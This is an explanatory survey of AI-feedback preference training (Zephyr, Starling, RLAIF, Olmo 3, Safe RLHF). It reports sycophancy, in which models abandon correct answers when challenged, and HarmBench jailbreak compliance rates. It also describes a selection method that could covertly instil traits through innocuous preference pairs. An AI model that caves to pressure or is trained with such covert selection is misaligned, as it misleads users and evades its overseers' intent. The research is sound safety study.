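Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained on more than a million human comparisons. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model, Llama 2-Chat scored slightly higher, at 92.7% to 90.6%. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading closed models at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 provided both the training grades and the test scores, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models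 trained on its own output. Some of the gain may also come from imitating GPT-4, which got the highest grades in UltraFeedback and so wrote many of the chosen answers.

Tunstall and colleagues did not consider safety, and their published samples suggest that DPO did little to improve it. Zephyr wrote a scam text message both before and after DPO, and the only improvement was a final note saying the message was fake and for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues thought adding harmful prompts to the preference data would probably make the model safer.

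### Nectar and the order of the answers

Starling-7B, from the University of California, Berkeley, was trained on rankings instead of grades. The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback* describes its dataset, Nectar, which has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each. The answers come from GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5, and smaller open models such as Llama 2-Chat 7B. GPT-4 ranked each set of seven from best to worst, which gives 21 pairs per prompt and about 3.8 million pairs in total.

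Models that rank answers can show position bias, favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. GPT-4 tended to rank the first and second answers highest. Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that changing only the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B, an early open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions when ChatGPT was the judge.

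With two answers, a developer can ask the judge to compare them in both orders and average the results, as Google researchers did in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, a much weaker preference than the initial 80%. The researchers found that smaller judges had more position bias.

Seven answers can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so averaging over every order is not practical. *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) describes how the Nectar team instead had GPT-4 compare the answers in a random order as it worked out the ranking. This keeps any one model from benefiting from the order every time, but the order can still make a single ranking wrong.

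To test how often rankings change, Devine built a similar dataset with 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and seven answers to each, and had GPT-4 rank every set five times. Only the order of the answers and the order in which GPT-4 had to discuss them changed between rankings. Just 8.4% of the top answers came top all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom answers always came bottom. With random rankings, the same answer would come top every time in about 0.04% of cases, so GPT-4's rankings contain real information. But they are also noisy, and GPT-4 ranked each set in Nectar only once.

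Noise in the rankings affects training. Devine trained one model on all his data and another on the half with the most consistent rankings, and the second model did better in five of the six languages he tested. Nectar's rankings may be more stable than his, because its answers came from models that differed more in ability.

### How Starling was trained

Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* (2023), describe a model trained in two stages, first a reward model and then reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from each whole ranking through a "K-wise" loss, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two answers to any number $K$:

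$$\mathcal{L}_{K} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{\,r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\,r(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is the best answer to prompt $x$, $y_K$ is the worst, and $r$ is the reward model's score. Each fraction is the probability of picking the next-best answer from those left. For Nectar, $K$ is 7, so a ranking consists of six choices. If the reward model scores all seven answers equally, it gives the correct ranking a probability of 1 in 5,040, and the loss is about 8.5. With two answers, the formula becomes the ordinary reward-model loss.

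A developer could also split each ranking into pairs, as *RED* (2024) did to train a reward model on Nectar. But the 21 pairs from each ranking all come from one judgement by GPT-4, and training on them separately treats them as independent, which the K-wise loss avoids.

The assistant itself started as OpenChat 3.5, an existing assistant built on Mistral 7B. The team trained it with advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), a reinforcement learning method that minimises

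$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} - \frac{A(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)^2\right]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, and $a$ is the next token. The advantage $A(s,a)$ estimates how much more reward the model can expect after choosing that token than it would get on average from the same point. The coefficient $\lambda$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point, like $\beta$ in DPO. If a token's advantage is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the target log-ratio is 2, so the token should become about seven times as probable as it was at the start. APA uses answers that the model writes during training, unlike DPO on a fixed dataset.

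Starling improved on OpenChat in both tests where GPT-4 was the judge, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell slightly.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 7.81 | 88.51% | 64.3% |
| Starling-7B | 8.09 | 91.99% | 63.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 7.34 | 90.60% | 61.4% |
| Claude 2 | 8.06 | 91.36% | 78.5% |

Starling matched Claude 2 on the two chat tests but was almost 15 percentage points behind on MMLU. According to The Decoder, the Berkeley team thought the training had mainly improved the style of the answers, especially their helpfulness and safety. The team also pointed out that GPT-4's preferences might differ from people's. Since GPT-4 both ranked the training answers and judged the tests, the gains show that Starling learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly.

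### Safety tests of Zephyr and Starling

The Berkeley team presented Starling as an improvement in both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the only evidence for harmlessness was its MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores, which is weak evidence because those benchmarks mostly measure helpfulness. The team also acknowledged that Starling was vulnerable to jailbreaks because it had not been trained to resist them.

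*HarmBench* (2024) provides an independent test of both models. It counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly attempts the harmful task, even badly, so a model can't look safe just because it lacks ability. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer on the benchmark's standard set, both when asked directly and when the request included a human-written jailbreak.

| Model | Direct request | Human-written jailbreak |
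|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| Starling-7B | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (later release) | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| Mistral's 7B assistant | 46.0% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Jailbreaks made almost no difference to Zephyr, because it already complied with most harmful requests. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Zephyr had beaten on MT-Bench, refused every harmful request made without a jailbreak. The 7-billion-parameter version did too, so size doesn't explain the difference. Meta had trained both on human judgements of safety as well as helpfulness. However, an automated attack that searches for text to add to the request succeeded against the 70B version 36% of the time.

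Starling was safer than Zephyr on these requests, but when requests came with background material, such as a document for the model to use, both complied about 87% of the time. Starling also gave more harmful answers than OpenChat, which suggests that its training may have made it less safe. However, HarmBench used a later version of OpenChat than the one Starling started from, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Even so, the results don't support the claim that the training made Starling more harmless.

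GPT-4's rankings do seem to have contained some information about harm. In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored the safe answer higher 76.7% of the time, and a later 34-billion-parameter model did so 78.2% of the time. On *RMB* (2024), an independent benchmark, the larger model picked the less harmful of two answers in 75% to 96% of cases, depending on the kind of harm, and did better in every category than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another open reward model.

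One likely reason Starling complied so often is that its reward model was wrong on almost a quarter of such pairs, so harmful answers could often score well. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the reward model probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer answers and certain formats, and a detailed harmful answer can have both advantages over a short refusal. Reinforcement learning can only correct behaviour that comes up in training, so if few of the training prompts were harmful, Starling had little opportunity to learn to refuse.

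Mistral 7B, Zephyr's base model, can be trained to refuse harmful requests. The HarmBench team trained it on UltraChat, as Zephyr's developers had, but also trained it to refuse a changing set of automatically generated attacks. The resulting model gave harmful answers to only 1.0% of direct requests.

### AI labels compared with human labels

Although Zephyr and Starling had safety problems, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, by Lee and colleagues at Google, found that AI labels were better than human labels for harmlessness. They trained two versions of the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, one on human preferences and one on labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large, and kept the rest of the training the same. They repeated this for three tasks, which were summarising Reddit posts, being helpful in conversation, and being harmless in conversation. The prompts and human labels for the two conversation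 tasks came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

People then judged the results on the first two tasks by choosing between answers from different models. For harmlessness, they rated each answer on its own as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe.

| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
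| Helpful conversation: preferred to the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless conversation: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% |

Only 64% of the SFT model's answers were harmless. On summaries and helpfulness, the differences between the model trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels were not statistically significant, and people liked the two about equally in direct comparisons. Both models wrote longer answers than the SFT model, which may have helped them, but they still beat it after a correction for length. Combining human and AI labels was no better than using human labels alone.

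AI labels may work better for harmlessness because they are more consistent. Anthropic's crowdworkers each used their own idea of harm, and a single model with fixed instructions is likely to apply a steadier standard. The model's standard may also be closer to that of the people who judged the final answers, who did not write the original labels.

The main difference from Zephyr and Starling is what the labeller judged. PaLM 2 compared answers to prompts that people had written to provoke harmful behaviour, and picked the safer one. GPT-4's grades in UltraFeedback had no safety criterion. The results are therefore compatible. A model can provide useful harmlessness labels if the prompts and instructions are about harm, but good helpfulness labels don't replace them.

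The labeller doesn't have to be stronger than the model in training, either. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small provided the labels for summaries, people still preferred the trained model to the SFT model 68% of the time, only slightly less than with the larger labeller. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. During reinforcement learning, they had a model grade each answer from 1 to 10 and computed

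$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

where $P(i\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the model assigns to grade $i$. If it gives a 70% probability to an 8 and 30% to a 6, the score is 7.4, which they then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Because the grader judges new answers directly, there is no reward model to become outdated as the assistant changes. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the grader, people preferred the result to the SFT model 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpfulness. For helpfulness, the grader was the same model that the training started from, so the model improved by grading itself. They did not try this for harmlessness.

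It is uncertain how far the harmlessness result applies to open models. The PaLM 2 models are closed, so other researchers can't download the trained versions and test them with jailbreaks or further fine-tuning. The share of harmless answers also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

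## Who writes the answers being compared

AI feedback involves writing answers and choosing between them, and different models often do the two tasks. In some recipes, a fixed rule chooses the better answer instead of a model.

| Recipe | Who wrote the answers | How one became "chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The model in training | A feedback model compared them |
| Hugging Face's replication | Mistral's assistant | The revision always won |
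| Zephyr | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 graded them |
| Tülu 3 | A pool of models, including Tülu 3's own SFT version | GPT-4o graded them |
| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | The larger model's answer always won |

Among strong models, the choice of labeller seems to matter little, but the choice of models that write the answers can make a much bigger difference. The Tülu 3 team had five models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, label the same answers to 10,000 prompts, and trained a model on each set of labels. The resulting models all had average benchmark scores between 56.6 and 57.3 and safety scores between 61.6 and 62.8.

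### Imitating GPT-4 instead of learning its preferences

Zephyr's developers used GPT-3.5's answers for SFT and GPT-4's judgements for preference training, a common combination at the time. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether this combination made AI feedback look more useful than it was. A developer who can pay for GPT-4 to compare answers can also pay for it to write them, and train the model to imitate the results.

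They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset of conversations with answers from GPT-3.5, and collected new answers from GPT-4 and Claude. They then trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, in three ways:

1. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.
3. SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90%. GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model in training.

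SFT used few prompts, but adding more SFT data barely improved the scores. The test also favoured AI feedback, because GPT-4 judged the final models on AlpacaEval with the same instructions it had followed when labelling the pairs. DPO therefore trained the models on almost exactly what the test measured.

AI feedback improved on SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did at least as well for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and labelled the pairs, preference training added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

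The gains also depended on the base model. GPT-4's feedback improved Llama 7B much less than the other models, possibly because Llama 7B's own answers were too poor to learn from. To test this, Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the resulting AlpacaEval win rates, which have standard errors of about 1.7 points.

| Model trained | Pairs with Llama's answers | Pairs with Mistral's answers |
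|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The swap made little difference, so Llama's answers were not the main problem. For helpfulness, a model learned about as well from another model's answers as from its own.

Sharma and colleagues explain the advantage of imitation with a small simulation. A student chooses among 100 actions and usually picks ones near the 40th percentile of quality, while a teacher picks ones near the 80th. Preference training on the student's choices improves the student, but imitating the teacher works better, because the student's pairs contain almost no actions as good as the teacher's. Similarly, GPT-4 can't choose an excellent answer if one option comes from GPT-3.5 and the other from a weaker model. The simulation doesn't explain why preference training failed to help when GPT-4 had written one answer in each pair. Sharma and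 colleagues suggest that the base models may have had limited capacity to improve further.

Some of Zephyr's gain from preference training may therefore come from seeing better answers than GPT-3.5's. The argument doesn't apply to human feedback, since people usually find it easier to compare good answers than to write them. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more compute than writing one, because it has to read both. The experiments also measured only helpfulness.

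### Safety training on a model's own answers

Who writes the answers seems to matter much more for safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each base model with SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 safety prompts and trained each model on them with DPO.

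In some versions, the chosen answer always came from an outside source and the rejected one from the model in training. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a group. The researchers tested the results on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and had GPT-4o score each answer from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a successful attack. The table shows their average results over the six models.

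| Chosen and rejected answers | Average attack success rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer over the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's answer over the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six small models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 4–39% |
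| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 1–29% |

All six models had the lowest rate when both answers in each pair were their own. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 10% with pairs of its own answers and 53% when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers. The pattern was similar with harmful prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

When the researchers repeated the comparison with general prompts, changing who wrote the answers moved each model's average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most two percentage points. Some individual scores changed more. One Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, compared with 43% and 39% when it learned from its own answers. None of the five tests measures how helpful a model is in conversation.

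The human-preferred answers came from versions of Alpaca, an early research assistant, and worked just as badly as GPT-4o's. The problem therefore doesn't seem to be the use of a stronger model's answers, which is the danger Wang and colleagues emphasise. In all three of the worst versions, the label depended only on who wrote the answer, so when the model in training politely declined a harmful request, its refusal still became the rejected answer. After 50,000 safety examples, this probably happened fairly often.

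The fairest comparison is therefore between the versions in which a reward model picked both answers. A model's own answers still did best there, with an average rate of 14% compared with 22% and 28% for the two pools, but their advantage was much smaller.

With only 100 test prompts, a rate of 27% has a standard error of more than 4 points, which is enough to explain some of the smaller gaps, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen 2, but not the difference between 10% and 53%. The judging is also open to question, because in the published example, three answers that scored 5 describe what a hacking script should do without including any code. A second measure, based on typical refusal phrases, gives a different order, with the pool of 11 models doing best at an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for the models' own answers.

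The paper calls its test prompts jailbreaks, but they appear to be plain harmful requests. The researchers did not test for over-refusal, so the safest models may also have refused harmless requests more often.

### Authorship as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues think that when different models write the chosen and rejected answers, the model being trained can reduce its loss without learning anything about safety. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen answer, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, but it fell slowly when the model being trained wrote both answers. A loss of 0.01 means the model assigns a 99% probability to the chosen answer being preferred, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 requires a gap of 46 between the two log-ratios. The model can create that gap by raising the probability of GPT-4o's typical phrasing throughout a long answer.

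The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but often failed to separate the best of the model's own answers from the worst. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the classifier did moderately well. If it could barely separate the answers, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety.

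Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for the shortcut. Take a feature unrelated to quality, such as bullet points. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers with that feature from the model that writes all the chosen answers, and $p_r$ the share from the model that writes all the rejected ones. A classifier that sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, finds the chosen answer with accuracy

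$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, a classifier can tell which model wrote an answer with 75% accuracy from the bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs doesn't improve this accuracy, because the difference between the two models stays the same. Combining bullet points with other features makes the shortcut more accurate. On school mathematics problems, a classifier using only formatting could tell one pair of models apart perfectly.

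If one model writes both answers, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal unless the judge favours the feature, so the accuracy is about 50%. With a pool of writers and a judge, each model's answers are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, which weakens the shortcut but may not remove it. This matches Wang and colleagues' results, in which fixed pairings did worst, pools did better and a model's own answers did best.

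It is still unclear which features the models learned. In one test with human-preferred answers, the attack success rate was 51%. It was 49% after Wang and colleagues matched the answers' average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched the answers' relevance. The shortcut is a plausible explanation, but so far the evidence for it in safety training is correlational.

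### Tülu 3's mixed pairs

The Tülu 3 team built its pairs much as Zephyr's developers did, but used GPT-4o as the grader and newer models to write the answers. Some of these models were much larger than the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

For some prompts, one of the answers came from Tülu 3's own SFT version. The team calls these pairs on-policy, although the other answer came from a different model. They make up about 7% of the pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding such pairs improved the average benchmark score compared with using only off-policy data.

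This partly fits Wang and colleagues' results. GPT-4o compared the answers, so authorship did not decide the label, and the training data included some of Tülu 3's own answers. But the larger models probably won most comparisons against Tülu 3's SFT version, so some of the shortcut should remain. The pipeline is closer to the pools in *More is Less*, which gave intermediate results, than to training on a model's own answers. The team also chose the mixture for its average performance and for skills such as following precise instructions, so the choice was not a test of which data work best for safety.

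### Delta learning and Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers relied much more on fixed pairings, based on work by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from two answers worse than its own, as long as one is clearly better than the other. The "delta" is the difference in quality.

Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote about 5.9 per answer.

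| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's output more like the examples. DPO took it far past them, until the model was turning nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs showed only that more headings were better and set no upper limit.

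Geng and colleagues found a similar contrast with answers that really differed in quality. They removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5. Sharma and colleagues found imitation better than preference training, but their base models were imitating a much stronger model, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was already better than the models whose answers it saw.

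Geng and colleagues then simplified Tülu 3's recipe. They kept its prompts and SFT model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B every rejected one. Generating the answers took about 6% as much computing as for Tülu 3, and the new recipe didn't need GPT-4o's labels, which had cost about $10,000. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average score over 11 benchmarks.

Ettinger and colleagues used this approach for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning had made the model worse, but it improved when they paired Qwen3 32B's answers, as the chosen ones, with those of the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Using a large pool of models was impractical because few open models revealed their reasoning. The dataset has 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them from safety datasets. Pairs of this kind also made up about half the preference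 data for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 selected the winning and losing answers from those written by a pool of 23 models.

In the paired Qwen answers, each label depends only on which model wrote the answer, a feature that Wang and colleagues warn about. If the larger Qwen complied with a harmful request and the smaller one declined, the harmful answer would be labeled as the better one. However, the rejected answers come from another model, so DPO doesn't directly train Olmo 3 to avoid its own refusals, which could happen in Wang and colleagues' worst versions. Safety prompts are also a small part of the data, and SFT had already covered safety. Olmo 3's safety scores changed by less than four points in either direction during DPO. A proper test would require training the same Olmo checkpoint on pairs of its own answers and comparing the results.

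It is also disputed whether delta learning works as well as a judge for general ability. Curci and colleagues took the preference data of Olmo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and replaced the answers with ones from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Training on the original data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the replacements lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs of models. Six other models also did worse when trained on answers from a single Qwen pair than when trained on the original data.

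Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved the average score for three of the four models tested. The gains were much smaller than those from judged data, so using a variety of models to write the answers helped but didn't replace the judge. Geng and colleagues' success with Tülu 3 may depend on the particular models or prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct's developers combined judged and unjudged data.

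### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A fixed pair of writers can also pass on differences in behaviour that nobody intended to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes a case in Olmo 3. Researchers at Stanford and Columbia challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 factual questions with messages such as "Are you sure?" and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

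The paired Qwen answers accounted for most of the increase. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase. Qwen3 32B gave in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered the rate to 0.6%, well below its starting level.

They then trained 15 models with different pairs of writers. The log ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the writers of the chosen and rejected answers give in. This form follows from DPO, whose implicit reward is also a logarithm of a ratio. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the best way to fit the labels is to give higher reward to answers that the first model is more likely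 to write relative to the second.

Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly during its original preference training, but it more than doubled when the researchers kept the prompts and replaced the answers with those of the two Qwen models.

The pairs looked harmless. Only 11 conversations in Olmo 3's data had a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly give in in any of them. Chosen answers agreed with the user's view slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it, and training on 75,000 random pairs was enough to produce the full effect.

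The researchers recommend using writers with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice could mean using a judge and a large pool. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions. The same reasoning suggests that a difference in how readily the two writers comply with harmful requests could also carry over, but they did not test this.

### Subliminal learning

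In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" unusually often.

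The student doesn't always acquire exactly the same trait as the teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 favourite colours, students often became more likely to name a colour related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a direction in its activations that pushes it towards the trait.

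However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small addition to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, the rank $r$ sets how much the addition can express, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. At rank 32, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model did so in 8.9%.

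Subliminal learning is also most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). The sycophancy in Olmo 3 came from ordinary text and from teachers in a different model family, so it may have a different cause. DPO's comparison of two writers' answers seems to be an important part of that cause, because SFT on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

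Someone could also select ordinary preference pairs to instil a trait deliberately. A method called logit-linear selection gives a teacher a system prompt $s$ that describes the trait, and scores each existing pair by

$$w = \frac{\Delta(x,y_c)-\Delta(x,y_r)}{|y_c|+|y_r|}, \qquad \Delta(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,s)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher and $|y|$ is the length of an answer. A high score means the system prompt makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, even if neither mentions the trait. With the preference data of Tülu 2.5, an earlier model, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced a more sycophantic student than training on 25,000 random pairs. With Olmo 3's paired Qwen answers, the same selection added less than three percentage points, probably because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

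## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness in training

Developers who have labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, whether from people or models, still have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. They can control this tradeoff by adjusting the mix of training data, by using a weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, or by setting a limit on harm and making the model as helpful as possible within it.

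### Mixing, weighting and limiting

Mixing is the simplest method. The developer puts helpfulness pairs and safety pairs into one dataset, and DPO then minimises

$$\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(D_H) + (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(D_S)$$

where $D_H$ and $D_S$ are the two sets of pairs and $\gamma$ is the share of helpfulness pairs. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, point out that each pair teaches only one of the two aims. A safety pair can reward a stock refusal, and nothing in that pair counts against the refusal for being useless.

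Training an SFT version of Llama 3 with DPO on safety pairs alone raised its share of harmless answers to harmful requests from 47% to 90%, but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 50% to 36%. DPO on helpfulness pairs alone raised the win rate to 68% but lowered the share of harmless answers to 30%.

Weighting requires two scores for every answer, $r_H$ for helpfulness and $r_S$ for harmlessness. Training maximises $w\,r_H + (1-w)\,r_S$, where the weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. If harmlessness is treated as a limit instead, training maximises $r_H$ alone, but only among models that are harmless enough.

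### The Pareto front

An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good on both aims and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of all such options. From any option on the front, a gain on one aim requires a loss on the other.

Suppose a model can answer a harmful request in three ways, with these invented scores out of 10:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted score, w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
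|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | **6.6** |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 4 | 9 | 8.0 | **6.5** | 5.5 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 10 | **8.2** | 5.5 | 3.7 |

All three answers are on the front. A rude refusal that scored 1 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness would not be, because the safe alternative scores higher on both. The bare refusal has the highest weighted score when $w$ is below 0.25, the safe alternative when $w$ is between 0.25 and about 0.615, and full compliance when $w$ is higher. A small change in $w$ near 0.615 therefore moves the model from the safe alternative, with a harmlessness of 9, to full compliance, with a harmlessness of 1.

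A minimum harmlessness of 8 rules out compliance and selects the safe alternative, the more helpful of the two remaining answers. Any minimum above 1 and up to 9 gives the same result. This result also doesn't depend on the scale of the helpfulness scores. If the helpfulness model gave scores twice as large, compliance would start to have the highest combined score at a weight of about 0.44, but a minimum harmlessness of 8 would still select the safe alternative.

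Setting a minimum score for one aim can also select answers that no weighting of the two scores would select. For example, a partly compliant answer that scores 5 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness would be on the Pareto front, because none of the other three answers beats it on both aims. But at every weight, one of the others has a higher weighted total. Requiring a harmlessness score of at least 6 would select the partly compliant answer.

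Changing the weight or the limit only picks a different point on the front. A method moves the front only if it reaches a combination of helpfulness and harmlessness that earlier methods can't reach at any setting. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so researchers train models at several settings and compare the results. If a new method produces a safer but less helpful model than an old one, it may just have picked another point on the same front, even if the average of the two scores is higher.

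How much training can reduce the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the source of the conflict. For a single harmful request, the best safe answer may always be less useful to the person asking than an unsafe one. But many studies measure harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones, so a model could in principle do very well on both. It falls short when it refuses ordinary requests or answers them badly, and better training can reduce these failures.

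### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method with a limit. Humans provided all of its preference labels. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide how to trade one against the other.

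The researchers at Peking University trained an ordinary reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. A limit on harm needs a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks because only the differences between its scores matter. The cost model's loss therefore has two extra terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

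Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for an answer that workers marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The extra terms push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

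$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Because the limit applies to the average, it can still allow some harmful answers. In the example above, requiring an average harmlessness of at least 8 would let the model comply one time in eight and offer the safe alternative otherwise, which is more helpful on average than always offering the alternative.

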